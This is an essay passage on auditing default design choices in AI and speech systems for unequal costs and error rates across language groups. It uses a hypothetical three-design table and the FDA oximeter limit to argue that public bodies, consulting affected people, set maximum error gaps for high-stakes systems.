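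Alignment researchers can better decide which defaults to audit by asking whether each one could mislead people about how safe a system is. A monitor that reads a fifth as much content in Odia could mislead them, as could a safety test that uses only studio recordings or a length penalty that shortens answers in some languages during training. These defaults affect methods that alignment researchers rely on, so checking them is part of doing that research properly. Higher bills and unflattering portraits are real harms, but product teams are better placed to fix them.

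On this view, the two kinds of work compete for resources much less than the dispute suggests. Counting tokens in 30 languages or running a test set through a telephone codec takes an engineer a few hours or days. Retraining a large model with a new tokenizer is very expensive and seldom worth doing for alignment alone. If researchers find no difference in a quick check, they can return to studying the model's goals with more reason to trust their measurements.

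### Who should choose between equal cost, equal error and the best average?

An audit can reveal a conflict without resolving it. In a hypothetical speech service, 90 percent of users speak a majority language and 10 percent speak a minority language.

| Design | Price ratio, minority to majority | Errors, majority | Errors, minority | Average errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 4% | 10% | 4.6% |
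| B | 1.0 | 5% | 9% | 5.4% |
| C | 2.0 | 7% | 7% | 7.0% |

Design A has the best average, B has equal prices and C has equal error rates. Engineers can fill in such a table and look for a fourth design that beats the others, but they have no special expertise in deciding how many extra errors for the majority are worth accepting to prevent one for the minority.

Prices are the easiest part to separate from the rest. A company could choose design A for its accuracy and charge minority speakers the same price per sentence as everyone else, spreading the extra cost over all its customers. For many consumer products, it seems reasonable to leave that decision to the company if it publishes the differences so that customers can compare suppliers.

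Errors are harder to compensate for. A refund does not help a patient whose low oxygen the device missed, and a person whom a face recognition system misidentifies may not be a customer. When a system's mistakes can injure people, or when people cannot avoid the system, a public body should set the largest acceptable gap after hearing from the people the errors would affect. The FDA's draft does this for oximeters, and because the limit of 1.5 points is public, Martin and colleagues could show what it would permit.

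Their study also suggests a way to include the people affected. A patient adviser helped design the study and sat on its management group, and the researchers held workshops with community organisations about recruiting Black and South Asian patients. These people had a say in the research but not in the legal limit. A regulator could ask a similar group whether a missed case or a false alarm is worse for them, and by how much.

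Strict equality of errors is rarely the best rule by itself. Design C makes the majority's results much worse to improve the minority's by two or three points, and a company could also equalize errors by making recognition worse for everyone. A more defensible rule for high-stakes systems is to set a maximum error rate for every group, then choose the qualifying design with the best average. If the maximum were 9 percent, the choice would be B. If it were 8 percent, only C would qualify, and the public body would have to explain to the majority why the extra errors were worth accepting.

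A phone has too many defaults to hold a consultation about each one. Most make no measurable difference between groups, and the simpler checks in the audit can identify those quickly. Public decisions are worth the trouble for the few defaults where a workable alternative exists, the difference between groups is large, and the people who are worse off cannot switch to another system.
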